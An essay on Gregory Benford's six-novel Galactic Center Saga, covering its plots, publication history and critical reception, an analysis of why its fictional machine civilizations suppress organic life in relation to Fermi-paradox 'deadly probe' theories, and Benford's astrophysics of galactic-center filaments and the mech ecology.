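# Gregory Benford's Galactic Center Saga and its machine civilizations

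## The six novels and how they came to be written

The Galactic Center Saga is a series of six science fiction novels that the American astrophysicist Gregory Benford published between 1977 and 1995. The novels describe a galaxy in which intelligent machines have outlived the species that built them and now suppress the remaining organic life, including humans. The first book begins with astronauts in the near future. By the last book, set much later, the surviving humans are fugitives around the black hole at the center of the Milky Way, and the machines, which they call mechs, have been hunting them for generations.

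The premise can be read as an explanation for the Great Silence, the absence of any sign of other civilizations in a galaxy old enough to have held many. Benford's galaxy has plenty of minds in it, but most of them are machines, and living things that attract notice tend not to last. The machines can spread so far because many are self-replicating. They build copies of themselves from materials they find, so a few arrivals at a new star can become a population. They are also an example of post-biological intelligence, which began with living creatures but now runs on machines or other non-living matter. Nigel Walmsley, the astronaut at the center of the first two books, disparagingly calls them "evolved adding machines."

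### A physicist who writes at night

Benford was born in Mobile, Alabama, in 1941. He received his doctorate in physics from the University of California, San Diego, in 1967, spent four years at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, and in 1971 joined the University of California, Irvine, where he stayed until 2006. He began writing stories as a student, for relief from studying, and sold his first in 1965. In *The Forward Thinker*, a 1994 Los Angeles Times profile, he described writing fiction as a hobby for evenings and weekends, although he had published 17 novels by then. His best-known novel is *Timescape* (1980), about scientists who try to send a warning back in time. It won the Nebula, the award that American science fiction writers give to one another's work.

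Benford writes hard science fiction, which may speculate where known science runs out but is not supposed to contradict it. He told the Los Angeles Times that it is fiction "about science the way it really is," and dismissed *Star Wars* and *Star Trek* as trash by comparison. If the mechs in this series win, hate, or evolve, he should give the reader a reason that a physicist or a biologist would at least recognize. It therefore makes sense to examine the books' claims about machines as arguments, though it would be strange to do so with most space adventures.

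### What happens in the books

*In the Ocean of Night* (1977) sends Walmsley, a British astronaut, to destroy an object on course for Earth. He discovers it is a derelict alien ship. Later he talks with the Snark, an alien machine probe that enters the solar system, and gradually works out that machines, not their makers, have inherited most of the galaxy.

In *Across the Sea of Suns* (1984), an older Walmsley travels to nearby stars aboard the starship *Lancer*. The crew find Watchers, ancient armed machines, orbiting other worlds. Meanwhile, alien creatures have appeared in Earth's oceans, and its nations slide into nuclear war. In this book, a few odd encounters grow into a general conflict between organic life and machines.

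*Great Sky River* (1987) has a new cast. Killeen belongs to Family Bishop, a clan of about two hundred on the run across the planet Snowglade after mechs destroyed their Citadel. The mechs have turned the once lush world into an arid plain that suits machines better (Kleiner, 2019, *The Great Sky River Trilogy by Gregory Benford*). A mech called the Mantis stalks the Family, and the survivors eventually escape in an old starship, the *Argo*.

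In *Tides of Light* (1989), the *Argo* reaches a planet that is breaking apart. The Myriapodia, enormous insectlike creatures that are part animal and part machine, are mining it by cutting it open with a cosmic string, a hypothetical thread-thin flaw in space-time. At one point Killeen falls through the planet's center. Quath, an unusually thoughtful member of the Myriapodia, captures and releases him, and eventually joins the Family on its journey. The local humans, led by a fanatic who calls himself His Supremacy, are less helpful.

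In *Furious Gulf* (1994), Killeen, now captain, steers the *Argo* toward the black hole. The ship enters the ergosphere, the region just outside a spinning black hole where nothing can stay still, and the crew finds a refuge there made of folded space-time. Killeen's adolescent son Toby wanders off through its passages. The Mantis and Nigel Walmsley both reappear.

*Sailing Bright Eternity* (1995) brings the two casts together and concludes the war. Walmsley tells how people came to the galactic center, and the mechs pursue three generations of Bishops (Killeen, his father and his son), who together hold the key to human survival.

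Benford returned to the setting at length once, in the novella "A Hunger for the Infinite," written for Robert Silverberg's anthology *Far Horizons* (1999). In it he tries to tell part of the story from a mech's point of view. Lucky Bat Books reprinted the novella in *The Galactic Center Companion* in March 2014. West, reviewing the book in *The Galactic Center Companion by Gregory Benford*, lists its other contents as pieces by Benford on the astronomy and on writing the series, one of his technical papers with its mathematics included, essays by two critics, and an interview. West recommends the background pieces to "hard-core Benford fans."

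### The jump after the second book

Between the second and third novels, the Earth, the astronauts and every familiar institution disappear from the story. The SF Encyclopedia lists the books as two separate sequences, "Ocean" and "Family Bishop."

Part of the explanation is simple distance. The galactic center lies about 25,000 light years away, so a ship that leaves Earth in the twenty-first century and stays below the speed of light cannot arrive much before the year 27,000. Once Benford decided that the story had to go there, it had to go to the far future as well. (Clocks run slow aboard a very fast ship, so relativity would let a traveler like Walmsley survive the trip.)

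Benford decided on the galactic center in stages. In *Life At Galactic Center*, a magazine essay of August 1995, he recalled realizing when he began the second novel that machines would obviously seek out the center for its energy. By the time he finished that novel, he had decided to do research on the region himself. For *Great Sky River*, he limited the setting to the innermost ten light years. He knew that the radiation there made humans very vulnerable, and chose it anyway "for dramatic effects." The setting suited what he calls his main theme, the superiority of machines in much of the galaxy, and meant that humans would take part in events without being the major players. A near-future astronaut would suit that theme poorly because, unlike Killeen, he has a planet to support him and can still imagine that his side matters.

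Sources disagree about how far in the future the later books are set. John G. Cramer, who reviewed *Great Sky River* for the *Los Angeles Times* when it came out, put it only several thousand years after the first two books, which is hard to reconcile with the distance to the galactic center. Kleiner places the first three Family Bishop books "more than twenty-eight thousand years in the future," and West gives the whole series a span of over 36,000 years. Other readers have gone as high as nearly 100,000. Kleiner's and West's figures are compatible, since Kleiner gives a minimum, and West had just read plot summaries in a book that Benford authorized. The best estimate is therefore that the saga ends somewhat more than 36,000 years after it begins.

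*Free Benford Audiobook*, a notice on the fan news site File 770, dates the start of the decline of humans to 3600 AD, which also looks wrong. If this refers to the humans at the galactic center, nobody traveling slower than light could have reached it by then. A missing zero would explain the error, but that is a guess.

### Twenty-four years of writing

Benford does not seem to have set out to write six books. *In the Ocean of Night* is a fixup, a novel assembled from previously published stories. The magazine *If* ran a story under the same title in 1972. "Icarus Descending" followed in 1973, "Threads of Time" in 1974, and "A Snark in the Night" in August 1977, the year the novel came out. Benford also worked a 1978 story, "Starswarmer," into *Tides of Light* (1989).

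Benford remembers that when he first took up the astronomy of the galactic center in the mid-1970s, he had already begun a series of novels that "seemed pointed in that direction." He credits his publisher with the series name, and the length of the series kept changing. In December 1987, Cramer still described the first two books as part of a projected trilogy. *Great Sky River* appeared that same month and began a new story that took three more novels to finish.

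The second novel was first published by Timescape Books, an imprint named after Benford's bestseller. Bantam, which was about to launch the Killeen books, issued an expanded and revised edition in 1987. The revision was presumably meant to connect the two halves of the series.

The later volumes came slowly. Five years passed between *Tides of Light* and *Furious Gulf*, and readers wrote to ask where the next book was. Benford blames his method of letting his subconscious do most of the work, which he says is easier but "stretches out projects." He reached the last volume in 1992 and finished it in the summer of 1994, by his own count twenty-four years after he started. That count puts the start in 1970, the year of his first novel, *Deeper than the Darkness*, and two years before the earliest of the magazine stories. The SF Encyclopedia associates the rewritten version of that novel, *The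 Stars in Shroud* (1978), with the saga, so the starting date depends a little on which works one includes.

Astronomy changed over the series' twenty-four years, which was a problem for a hard science fiction writer. Radio astronomers mapped the most striking structures near the galactic center, huge glowing filaments, only in 1984 and 1985, after the first two novels had been published. Benford concedes that some parts of those two books "are not representative of current thinking," and adds that such errors are to be expected. He does not list the mistakes, and he retracts only astronomy, nothing about the machines. He describes his ideas about machines as accumulating steadily over the same two decades, partly through conversations with the artificial intelligence researcher Marvin Minsky. The later books are therefore better evidence than the early ones of what Benford thought a machine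 civilization would be like.

Nothing suggests a seventh novel. The SF Encyclopedia's list of Benford's books, as of October 2025, has no volume of the saga after 1995. *Happy birthday, Gregory Benford* (Grossberg, 2026) marked his 85th birthday on January 30, 2026, and mentioned that he had suffered a stroke a few years before. The film director Jan de Bont announced a television version in 2001, but nobody had made it by 2022.

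### Standing

The saga received award nominations but won no major prizes. *In the Ocean of Night* was a finalist for the Nebula and for the *Locus* magazine readers' award, *Great Sky River* for the Nebula, and *Tides of Light* for the *Locus* award. Among the shorter pieces, the career summary in Locus' *Gregory Benford* lists "A Snark in the Night" as a finalist for the Hugo, which fans vote on, and "Swarmer, Skimmer," a 1981 novella about the creatures in Earth's oceans, as a Nebula nominee. Benford's two Nebulas were for other work, *Timescape* and a 1974 story he wrote with Gordon Eklund.

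Critics have mostly admired the saga's scale and had doubts about its characters. In the SF Encyclopedia's *Benford, Gregory*, Brian Stableford and John Clute call the saga Benford's "major large-scale project" and rank him among the leading writers of hard science fiction. They single out the talkative partial recordings of dead ancestors that the Bishops carry in their heads as an interesting early use of an idea that later became common. Of his work in general, they say that his grasp of character sometimes faltered and that his larger stories have an "almost impersonal sweep." Some of that impersonality may be deliberate in a series about how little human beings matter, but it is still a drawback for the reader over six volumes.

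The *Publishers Weekly* review of the last book, *Sailing Bright Eternity*, said that Benford had taken hard science fiction to "either its apotheosis or its death knell." The reviewer warned that several chapters might confound even readers who had followed Walmsley from the beginning, and added that fiction built on quantum effects and particle physics often reads more like fantasy than like traditional science fiction. This matters to anyone who wants to take the books' ideas seriously, because the closer the story gets to the black hole, the harder it is for an ordinary reader to tell which ideas Benford extrapolated from physics and which he made up.

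The first comprehensive study of Benford, George Slusser's *Gregory Benford* (University of Illinois Press, 2014), appeared almost twenty years after the saga ended. Slusser taught comparative literature at the University of California, Riverside, and curated its large science fiction collection. His book covers Benford's essays and scientific articles as well as the novels, traces his literary and scientific sources, and includes a new interview. A reviewer in *Science Fiction Studies* wrote that it filled a "scandalous scholarly gap," and *Choice*, a review journal for academic libraries, praised its careful examinations of Benford's conference papers, the Galactic Center books and the science thrillers. Slusser was not a distant observer, since Benford had given papers at the Eaton conferences, which share a name with the collection Slusser ran. But his reading of the scientific papers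 probably matters more than his lack of distance, because Benford's fiction relies so heavily on his physics.

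## Why the machines outlast organic life and attack it

Benford first explains why machines run the galaxy in a conversation near the Moon. In *In the Ocean of Night*, NASA sends Walmsley to meet the Snark with a nuclear weapon aboard his ship. The Snark disables his conventional weapons and starts talking. It tells him that organic civilizations are inherently unstable. They flourish brilliantly but sooner or later destroy themselves, while the autonomous machines they made survive and keep evolving, which is why the galaxy is so quiet. The Snark also concedes that machines cannot truly compete with organic beings, who live "in the universe of essences." Walmsley refuses to fire. His superiors override him and launch the missile, but the Snark outruns it.

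The speech explains why machines are left over, but hardly why they would attack anyone. *Across the Sea of Suns* supplies most of the rest. Put together, the argument of the two novels runs roughly like this:

1. Organic species that develop technology build intelligent machines, some of which can copy themselves.
2. Organic civilizations soon destroy themselves.
3. Their machines survive, make copies and go on evolving.
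4. Most of the old minds in the galaxy are therefore machines.
5. New organic technology threatens those machines.
6. Suppressing a technological species early is cheap.
7. So the machines keep watch over living worlds and attack technology when it appears.

The attack depends on steps 5 and 6, because the first four steps alone could just as well produce a galaxy full of machines that ignored us.

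Benford gave a shorter explanation in a 2019 interview with Jean Marie Ward, *Gregory Benford Interview*. He said machine intelligence dominates the galaxy "because they last longer," whereas people tend to wear out. This differs from the Snark's claim. Individuals wear out, but a species can last long after its individual members die. Durability helps explain why machines survive, but without the suicides there should also be some very old organic civilizations.

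If organic species soon destroy themselves, it is unclear why the machines would need to attack them. The Snark's concession is the best answer the first novel offers. *By the Light of That Ship in the Sky* (2017), James Davis Nicoll's review of that book, describes the machine cultures as long-lived but generally stagnant, and intelligent animals as short-lived but inventive enough to be a serious threat. A few centuries of invention might be enough for them to do real damage, or to leave behind newer machines that compete with the old ones.

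### Two theories of the Watchers

In *Across the Sea of Suns*, Walmsley thinks that a machine civilization posts Watchers to guard or destroy planets with organic life. Most of his shipmates on *Lancer* find this too speculative. They think that Watchers are weapons that nobody now controls, left over from species that killed themselves. Both theories can explain a ruined planet with an old weapon in orbit, but they differ on planets where the natives are still alive or where nobody could have built the weapon.

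*Lancer* reaches its first destination in 2061. This is Isis, a planet with one side always facing its red dwarf star. Radio astronomers on the Moon had detected signals from Isis forty years earlier. The signals turn out to come from primitive nomads, whom the crew call EMs because their bodies send and receive electromagnetic waves. A satellite orbiting Isis is at least a million years old, about the age of the bombardment that ended the EMs' civilization. When humans try to get into a satellite, it retaliates and kills a great many of them. None of this shows which theory is right, since an abandoned weapon might also shoot at intruders.

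Walmsley and the ship's mathematicians then interpret the EMs' transmission as an account of how their advanced technology once attracted machines that leveled their cities from orbit and cracked the planet's crust. This supports Walmsley's view, but the account is in an alien language and describes events a million years old, and Walmsley is hardly a neutral interpreter. His view also fits the date of the alien wreck he explored on the Moon in the first novel. The wreck fell there about a million years ago, carrying a powerful anti-spacecraft weapon, and he infers that it destroyed the Watcher assigned to Earth. A single campaign would explain why both systems saw fighting at about the same time.

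The EMs have survived because a Watcher attacks high technology but ignores the built-in features of organisms. They used genetic engineering to give themselves nervous systems of silicon and transistors, along with organs that work as radios. A Watcher would attack a transmitter on a hilltop, but it treats the EMs as animals even when they transmit, so they can call to other organic species without being attacked.

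*Permanence*, an essay on the Great Silence by the astronomer Milan Ćirković, describes a 1987 paper in which the paleontologist David Raup speculated that natural selection on other planets might produce animals that use radio. Raup thought their signals would persist much longer than those of any civilization, because cultures change faster than bodies do. The EMs engineered their radio abilities rather than evolving them, but they get the same benefit.

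The EMs try to speak to a human messenger by radar and accidentally cook him. The human standby team mistakes this for an attack and massacres the EMs without any machine's involvement.

The ship next reaches a frozen moon that also has a Watcher in orbit. The moon seems uninhabited, so the crew at first think it refutes Walmsley, who expected Watchers around worlds that had once had a technological species. It should also have made them doubt that the Watcher was a suicide weapon, since a world without natives has nobody to build one. Ted Landon, the ship's de facto leader, tries to have Walmsley put into hibernation. Walmsley breaks out during the medical preparations, escapes to the moon, and finds a much-reduced civilization living in an ocean under ten kilometers of ice. Its people had links to the EMs before the Watcher came. The Watcher cannot reach them through the ice, but it keeps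 them from reaching the surface and developing technology.

This is the strongest evidence against the crew's theory. The people under the ice did not kill themselves, and the machine overhead is still containing them. The theory could still hold if a war between the moon and Isis left weapons at both places, but it would then be much less simple.

Accounts of the novel disagree about which star the moon belongs to. Slusser's chapter on the first two books, *Galactic Center Two*, puts it at Epsilon Eridani, while other summaries put it at Ross 128. Ross 128 seems more likely because people on Earth suspect that the creatures invading their oceans came from there, which gives *Lancer* a reason to go. The two stars are at similar distances from Earth, and the choice between them doesn't affect the argument.

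### The war on Earth

The machines attack Earth with very little machinery. Mysterious spaceships drop two kinds of sea creature into the oceans: Swarmers, which ram and sink ships, and Skimmers, which leap and skim like dolphins. Larry Niven, in *Horror Stories for Bright People*, his review of the first three novels for Reason, adds that both are intelligent, that someone has kidnapped them, and that they blame humans for it. The creatures multiply, and international trade stops. Orbiting defense stations destroy one another in the confusion over who the enemy is. When the Swarmers start coming ashore, each superpower suspects the other of being responsible, and they escalate to full nuclear war. The machines had been trying to cause this war, and they now send a fleet against what is left.

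The plan requires little work from the machines, because the Swarmers are a self-replicating weapon they did not have to build, and human missiles do most of the killing. The plan also fits Walmsley's theory far better than that of his shipmates, who thought one organic species was seizing another's planet, which does not explain the fleet.

But the war also weakens the case for premise 2, that organic civilizations destroy themselves. If machines provoke nuclear wars, they may have caused some of the ruins that look like suicides. The claim that organic species always destroy themselves also came from a machine.

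The novel has two endings. In the 1984 version, the news from Earth drives the crew to turn *Lancer*'s fusion exhaust on the Watcher. They cripple it, but it retaliates and damages their drive. In his prologue to *A través del mar de soles*, the Spanish translation of the revised text, the critic Miquel Barceló describes the earlier ending as more hopeless and almost closed. He confirms that Benford changed it so that the stories of Walmsley and Killeen could meet in later books.

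The 1987 revision slightly changes one chapter and adds another. The crew blind the Watcher by coating it with a native life-form that eats metal, then board it. Inside they find a fast ship and a map of the galaxy marked with the places important to the machines. Walmsley, now in charge, vetoes going home and takes them to the galactic center.

The new chapter connects the plots and adds the map, which is direct evidence that the machines operate across the galaxy. Until the boarding, Walmsley has only inferred a machine civilization from scattered worlds and one invasion. The metal-eating creature also gives the machines some reason to fear organic life, even life that has never built anything.

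### Berserkers and deadly probes

Science fiction readers would have recognized the crew's theory, which turns out to be wrong, because it is close to the explanation in Fred Saberhagen's Berserker stories. In that series, which began in the 1960s, war machines left over from a conflict between two alien races keep trying to destroy all life long after the war has ended. Some are automated bases the size of asteroids that build more of their kind. The SF Encyclopedia's entry on Benford refers readers to its article on Berserkers.

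Berserkers kill because their makers built them to, but Benford's machines adopted killing as a policy for their own reasons and are more selective. A Watcher leaves organisms alone until they build something, whereas a Berserker would have no reason to spare the EMs once it noticed them. Barceló quotes a letter in which Benford says he wants to write about a superior intelligence that may not care much about us, and indifference describes the Watchers better than hatred does. Machines can also disagree about a policy. The Snark, itself a machine, has every opportunity to harm Walmsley but lets him go home.

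Scientists were debating similar machines at the time. In 1980 the physicist Frank Tipler argued that self-replicating probes would spread unstoppably from star to star, and concluded from their absence that extraterrestrial intelligence does not exist. His reasoning, as Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026) explains it, was that if even one civilization had decided to send such probes, they should have reached every star by now. Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) lists Benford with Frank Drake, Carl Sagan and William Newman among those who took part in the early exchanges over Tipler's paper. The Snark's speech had appeared three years before that paper.

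David Brin (1983), in *The Great Silence*, surveyed the possible explanations. He started from the Drake equation, which estimates how many technological civilizations exist at one time:

E = R × f_g × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L

Here R is the rate at which stars form, f_g is the fraction of them that are suitable, and n_e is the number of habitable planets around each suitable star. The next three terms are the fractions of those planets that develop life, then intelligence, then detectable technology. L is how long a technological civilization lasts. Nobody has found any civilizations, so one of these numbers may be tiny.

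One of Brin's candidates is "deadly probes," self-replicating machines that destroy young civilizations. According to a lecturer's summary of the paper, also titled *The 'Great Silence'*, most explanations need every species to behave alike, for instance by staying home. Brin was wary of these because he thought diversity should prevail unless something enforces conformity. Deadly probes would enforce it by cutting L short soon after each species discovered radio, so the galaxy would be silent even if life and intelligence were common and travel was easy.

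The summary supposes that one species in ten thousand is paranoid enough to launch them. Brin's popular essay *Xenology* uses a figure of one million technological races. Together, these figures imply a hundred launches, and one would be enough. There has also been plenty of time for this to happen. Brin cites a calculation by Eric Jones that settlers could fill the galaxy within sixty million years, and Ćirković reports that the average Earth-like planet is almost two billion years older than Earth.

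*Xenology* names both Saberhagen's Berserkers and "Gregory Benford's variant." Brin then describes a paranoid species that programs probes to home in on radio signals and bomb the source. In the novels, however, the makers are long dead, and the machines are protecting themselves. Brin was not a detached judge of Benford's ideas, since the two wrote a novel together, *Heart of the Comet* (1986). His paper shows that something like Benford's scenario is consistent with what astronomers see. Many other scenarios are too, so this is weak evidence that any of it is true.

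### Objections to the premises

The lecturer's summary also contains a good objection to premise 2. Even if only one technological species in a hundred survived its early crisis, the survivors would have a long maturity and should dominate the galaxy by now. Self-destruction would therefore have to be almost universal, and the lecturer finds little to support that beyond an amorphous "aggressive instinct."

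But Benford's argument requires only that one species die out and that its machines survive and then suppress everyone else. The war on Earth suggests how they would deal with a species that had not yet destroyed itself.

Premise 3 assumes that machines stay intelligent indefinitely. Ćirković's essay examines the contrary idea, from Karl Schroeder's 2002 novel also called *Permanence*, that intelligence is an adaptation that lasts only as long as it is useful. On this view, a species that fully masters its technology can run it by instinct, the way people throw a stone, and descendants who no longer think eventually replace those who do. Ćirković objects that a civilization could build layers of safeguards against this decline, each ready to take over if the previous one failed.

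Schroeder's hypothesis concerns biological species, but it may also apply to machines if they evolve. Guarding a dead planet for a million years seems to require very little thought. The galaxy might then contain many ancient weapons but hardly any ancient minds, which is close to what Walmsley's shipmates believed.

The conclusion that most old minds are machines (premise 4) has held up better. Jeff Hester notes in *Waiting for Skynet* (2016) that machines could live on materials from common asteroids, while organic travelers would need temperate planets and might find the local biology lethal. Machine intelligence would need to arise only once to produce a galactic civilization.

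Hester is much less sure what such machines would want, which makes premise 5 vulnerable. He suggests they might choose their own motives and build them in, and he leaves open whether they would pursue war. *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI* goes further, arguing that traits like territoriality and the drive to expand come from biology and lose their relevance in post-biological intelligence. *Against the Empire* (2008) applies the same reasoning to the maxim that life tends to spread. Brin ended his 1983 paper with a much gentler possibility. In the passage that Science Frontiers reprints, he imagines older species keeping quiet, as adults do in a nursery, to avoid disturbing the child.

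Machines might also kill without feeling threatened. In Henry Cordova's *Attack of the Carbon Units* (2022), a short story written as a machine bulletin, machines fumigate living cells because the cells clog equipment and their waste corrodes it. One reader objected that advanced machines without serious scarcity would not need to fear competitors, and would rather preserve and study life as a rare form of matter. That seems plausible for many machines. But the deadly-probes argument requires only a few hostile ones, and if machines can choose their motives, it would be surprising if all of them chose well. The objections are stronger against the idea that machines in general should be expected to be hostile.

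Premise 6, that early suppression takes little effort, is the easiest to check against observation, because attackers should leave traces. Centauri Dreams' *Science Fiction and the Probe* cautions that the record so far can rule out only rapacious, highly visible technology, and a lone satellite over a quiet planet is neither. But Watchers can suppress life effectively and with little effort because they are already in place. Brin's probes might need centuries to hear a signal and arrive, so their absence today is only weak evidence against them, whereas a Watcher in our solar system would have picked up the first human broadcasts within hours. In the novels, the wreck on the Moon explains why it did not act. In reality, either there is no Watcher here or humans have not yet done whatever would provoke one.

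James Benford, Gregory's identical twin and also a physicist, has proposed a search for alien probes near Earth, though he has in mind probes built to observe, not armed ones. Centauri Dreams' *Looking for Lurkers* (2019) describes his plan to examine co-orbital objects, little-studied rocks that share Earth's orbital period and pass close by every year. The rocks would offer a probe materials, constant sunlight and a place to hide.

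The machines' choice to wait until life develops technology is also a little odd. Sterilizing a planet while it had only microbes might well take less effort than guarding it for a million years, and there would have been no EMs to find a loophole.

### The universe of essences

Much of premise 5 rests on the Snark's concession that organic beings have something machines lack, and "essences" is not much of an explanation. When James Davis Nicoll reread the first novel after several decades, he noticed a "vague mysticism re the machine/life divide" that he had forgotten. He also connects the stagnant machine cultures to a failure to foresee how quickly computers would improve. Computing power in the novel is so expensive that planners intend to use human brains to cover peak demand. (Nicoll admits that he would have complained just as much if Benford had been an early believer in the Singularity,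 the idea of runaway machine progress.)

The complaint about mysticism is fair for the Snark's speech, but perhaps less so for the two novels together. In Slusser's reading, Walmsley discovers on Earth and confirms among the stars that, in evolutionary terms, the boundary between machine and organism "is not clear cut." Many events in the plot support this view. The Snark explores Earth in the body of Walmsley's dead partner, Alexandria, which it controls through her medical implants. An alien computer permanently changes how Walmsley thinks. Workers aboard *Lancer* connect their nerves to heavy machinery and experience it as their own bodies. The EMs have transistors for nerves.

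If Slusser is right, the Snark is probably mistaken about essences. That makes the novels more coherent, but it gives the machines less reason to attack. They could still fear organic inventiveness, as in Nicoll's summary, but machines might become inventive too, especially after millions of years of evolution.

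## How the machine civilization evolves and thinks

Benford's mechs gather at the center of the galaxy for its energy and raw materials. His 1995 essay "Life At Galactic Center," published in *The Magazine of Fantasy & Science Fiction*, describes the conditions there. In the core, a million stars crowd into a single light year, about a hundredth of a light year apart. (Benford converts this to ten thousand times the distance from the Earth to the Sun, but the correct figure is about 630.) Stars packed that tightly have close encounters every hundred thousand years or so, which scramble the orbits of any planets and rain comets on them. An unshielded human would probably survive only hours, even a hundred light years from the center.

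In 1995 astronomers still didn't know whether there was a black hole at the galaxy's center. Benford thought the evidence pointed to one of about a million solar masses, though some astronomers held that a thousand solar masses would explain the same data. Astronomers have since tracked individual stars around their orbits. *Sagittarius A* (2025), a review of the results, puts the mass at 4.1 million suns.

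A black hole is a good power source because gas gets extremely hot as it spirals in. Benford estimated that this one should swallow about a thousandth of a star's mass each year. If the disk of infalling gas turned a tenth of that mass into light, which is typical, it would outshine a billion suns. Yet Benford puts the total output of the innermost fifteen light years at only about ten million suns, so the real black hole must be taking in much less gas than he estimated.

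His essay suggests a playful solution, that something may intercept the radiation, use it, and give off lukewarm heat instead. But the heat would still escape as infrared light and count toward the total, unless the machines were storing a great deal of energy.

### The filaments as electric circuits

Benford also studied the galactic center professionally, and he told Ward that the novels had led him to the problem. In 1984 the radio astronomer Mark Morris showed him a map of a huge arch near the center, over a hundred light years long and made of fibers about one light year wide. It first struck Benford as artificial, but he looked for a natural explanation and published one in the *Astrophysical Journal* in 1988.

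His model treats the filaments as parts of an electric circuit. It starts with a strong, orderly magnetic field that already fills the region. A cloud of slightly ionized gas moves across the field, which creates an electric field inside the cloud:

E = v × B

Here v is the cloud's velocity and B is the magnetic field. Benford (1989), in *Electrodynamics at Galactic Center*, assumed a field of about a milligauss, several hundred times weaker than the Earth's. For a cloud moving at 100 kilometers per second, that gives only a hundredth of a volt per meter, but over a light year it adds up to nearly a hundred trillion volts.

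The edge of the cloud then acts as a battery. It drives electrons along the magnetic field lines at close to the speed of light, and they give off the radio waves that astronomers detect. This current also creates its own magnetic field, which wraps around the current and squeezes it into a thin thread. If the wrapped field becomes about as strong as the field along the thread, the thread kinks.

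Radio astronomers soon found a filament with two kinks, which they named the Snake, and Benford counted it as a successful prediction of his model. In 1995 he thought his was the only remaining theory. But Bicknell and Li later joked in *Filaments in the Galactic Center* that there were by then more theories than filaments.

They also objected that measurements near the Snake implied a background field of about seven microgauss, more than a hundred times weaker than the model needs, and that Benford had not explained how the current could reach the kinks without losing its energy. Bicknell and Li kept his idea of a kinking thread, but in their version a rotating cloud twists the magnetic field like a rubber band until it knots.

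Even the kinks, Benford's best prediction, may have a different cause from the one he proposed. Yusef-Zadeh, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *G359.13142-0.20005*, found a source of X-rays and radio waves at the Snake's larger kink. They argue that a fast-moving object, probably a pulsar (the dense, spinning remnant of an exploded star), ran into the filament and bent it.

The strength of the field is still uncertain. *High Energy Emission from the Galactic Center* (2026) reports older estimates of a few milligauss for the brightest group of filaments, which would fit Benford's model, and newer ones of 0.1 to 0.4 milligauss for filaments more generally. But the model also needs a strong field between the filaments, and Zhang's *Radio filaments as Z-pinched Galactic center wind* (2024) notes that recent data do not appear to show one there. Like Benford, Zhang proposes that electric currents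 squeeze the filaments into shape, but attributes the currents to a wind of charged particles blowing out of the galactic center.

Astronomers now know of thousands of filaments, according to *A Catalog of Filaments in the Central Molecular Zone* (2025), but still have no agreed explanation for them. Wang (2026), in *X-ray thread/Nonthermal Radio Filament associations*, favors pulsars for some and, for others, magnetic reconnection, in which opposing field lines break and rejoin, releasing energy. Benford's original model, which he called a cartoon "doomed to fail somewhere," is therefore probably wrong as a general account, though the idea of a pinched current has survived.

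### Natural selection among machines

Benford argues in the essay that machines that can reproduce would "inevitably" fall under natural selection. Those that reached the center would specialize in using what they found there, and parasites, predators and prey would appear again. This is the essay's main claim about the mechs, and it does not depend on the filaments.

Machines that copy themselves do not inevitably evolve by natural selection. The copies must also differ, pass on their differences, and leave more or fewer descendants because of them. Benford says little about where the differences would come from. A machine can check a copy against the original and correct it, so a careful designer could probably make errors extremely rare.

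Still, machines at the galactic center could not count on perfect copying, because hard radiation damages their memories as well as their bodies. A single lineage that copied itself carelessly would be enough to start evolution. Its descendants would diversify, and some would begin to prey on other machines for their refined metal.

Benford also thought that evolution would go faster there. His reading suggested that development is generally quickest where the contrast between energy levels is greatest, and he cites volcanic vents on the ocean floor and the many species of the tropics. Those examples show that life can be abundant or varied in such places, but they don't necessarily show that it evolves quickly. A steep contrast would at least support many ways of surviving.

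The machines' intelligence complicates the comparison with biological evolution. Benford expects them to respond to selection with clever moves that serve long-term plans, so some of what he calls evolution is engineering. According to the Kirkus review of *Great Sky River*, the mechs evolved specialized hunters in retaliation for human raids on their factories. A mech engineer could design such a hunter without the many generations of raided factories that blind selection would need.

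### Grazers, predators and cleaners

Benford worked out the resulting ecology in short present-tense sketches before he put it into the novels. The longest sketch in the essay appears almost word for word in *Sailing Bright Eternity*, in a passage titled "Metallovore" that Barnes & Noble offers as an excerpt.

The photovores, at the bottom of the food chain, are huge thin sheets that live on light from the disk around the black hole. Some absorb infrared and others ultraviolet. They send out energy as microwave beams and keep their positions by signaling to one another.

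The photovores stay up because light pushes on them. That push and the black hole's gravity both weaken with the square of the distance, so a sheet that can hover at one height can hover at any height. Benford's feeding rate implies a disk as bright as a billion suns. If the black hole has the mass astronomers give it today, a light-absorbing sheet could weigh about a quarter of a kilogram per square meter, roughly as much as six layers of kitchen foil, which seems buildable. Around the much dimmer black hole that astronomers observe, the sheets would have to be impossibly thin.

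Metallovores eat photovores. A metallovore drifts down on mirrored wings, folds them, and plows into a clump of photovores. It shreds its prey and uses fusion heat to separate the wreckage into pure metals. It mostly catches photovores that have slipped into poor orbits or let their surfaces tarnish, so it removes the least efficient ones from the herd. Limpet-like machines live on the metallovore's skin and eat stray debris that would otherwise jam its mechanisms.

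The higher minds live farther out and use the energy that the herds collect. They also decide how the photovores move, though the photovores can barely sense them, so the system looks more like a ranch than a wilderness. Benford writes that without the metallovores the whole community would become less diverse and harvest less energy. That benefit alone would not cause metallovores to evolve, because natural selection favors traits that help a predator feed, whether or not they help the community. But the higher minds might keep metallovores to maintain the community's diversity and energy harvest.

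### Minds made of plasma

Closest to the disk, nothing made of metal or ceramic lasts long, but the phase creatures live there. They used to be ordinary mechs, but gave up solid bodies to absorb more energy. When radiation is intense, they exist as plasma, a gas of charged particles, and store the energy in patterns that extend across the plasma. When the radiation eases, they condense into glowing threads and broadcast power to lesser machines.

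The phase creatures think with circuits that have no wires, in which electrons follow magnetic fields that the currents themselves create. The physics is close to that of Benford's filament model and has the same weakness. In his 1989 summary, Benford wrote that small pinched currents are generally unstable and tend to kink, which would seriously disrupt any thinking that relied on them. He added that they can organize into larger, long-lived structures. The phase creatures depend on such structures forming and also on their holding memories, and the latter is pure speculation.

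Benford says the novels slowly developed the theme that intelligence depends on its substrate, the material it runs on. Machines could be intelligent, but in a different style from living things. The phase creatures fit this theme awkwardly, because they still share the metal mechs' thought patterns and converse with them despite having changed their substrate about as thoroughly as possible. Either a mind's style depends on its ancestry as well as its material, or the phase creatures make an effort to stay intelligible to the metal mechs.

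### Copies and the fear of death

Some mechs are what Benford calls anthology intelligences, each a single mind made of many linked machine minds. The one the Bishops know best is the Mantis. *Man Against Machine* (Brown, 2018) explains that the humans cannot kill it because it has spread its mind across several mechs. Shibo, the last survivor of another human family, brings it down with a weapon she designed, but it comes back.

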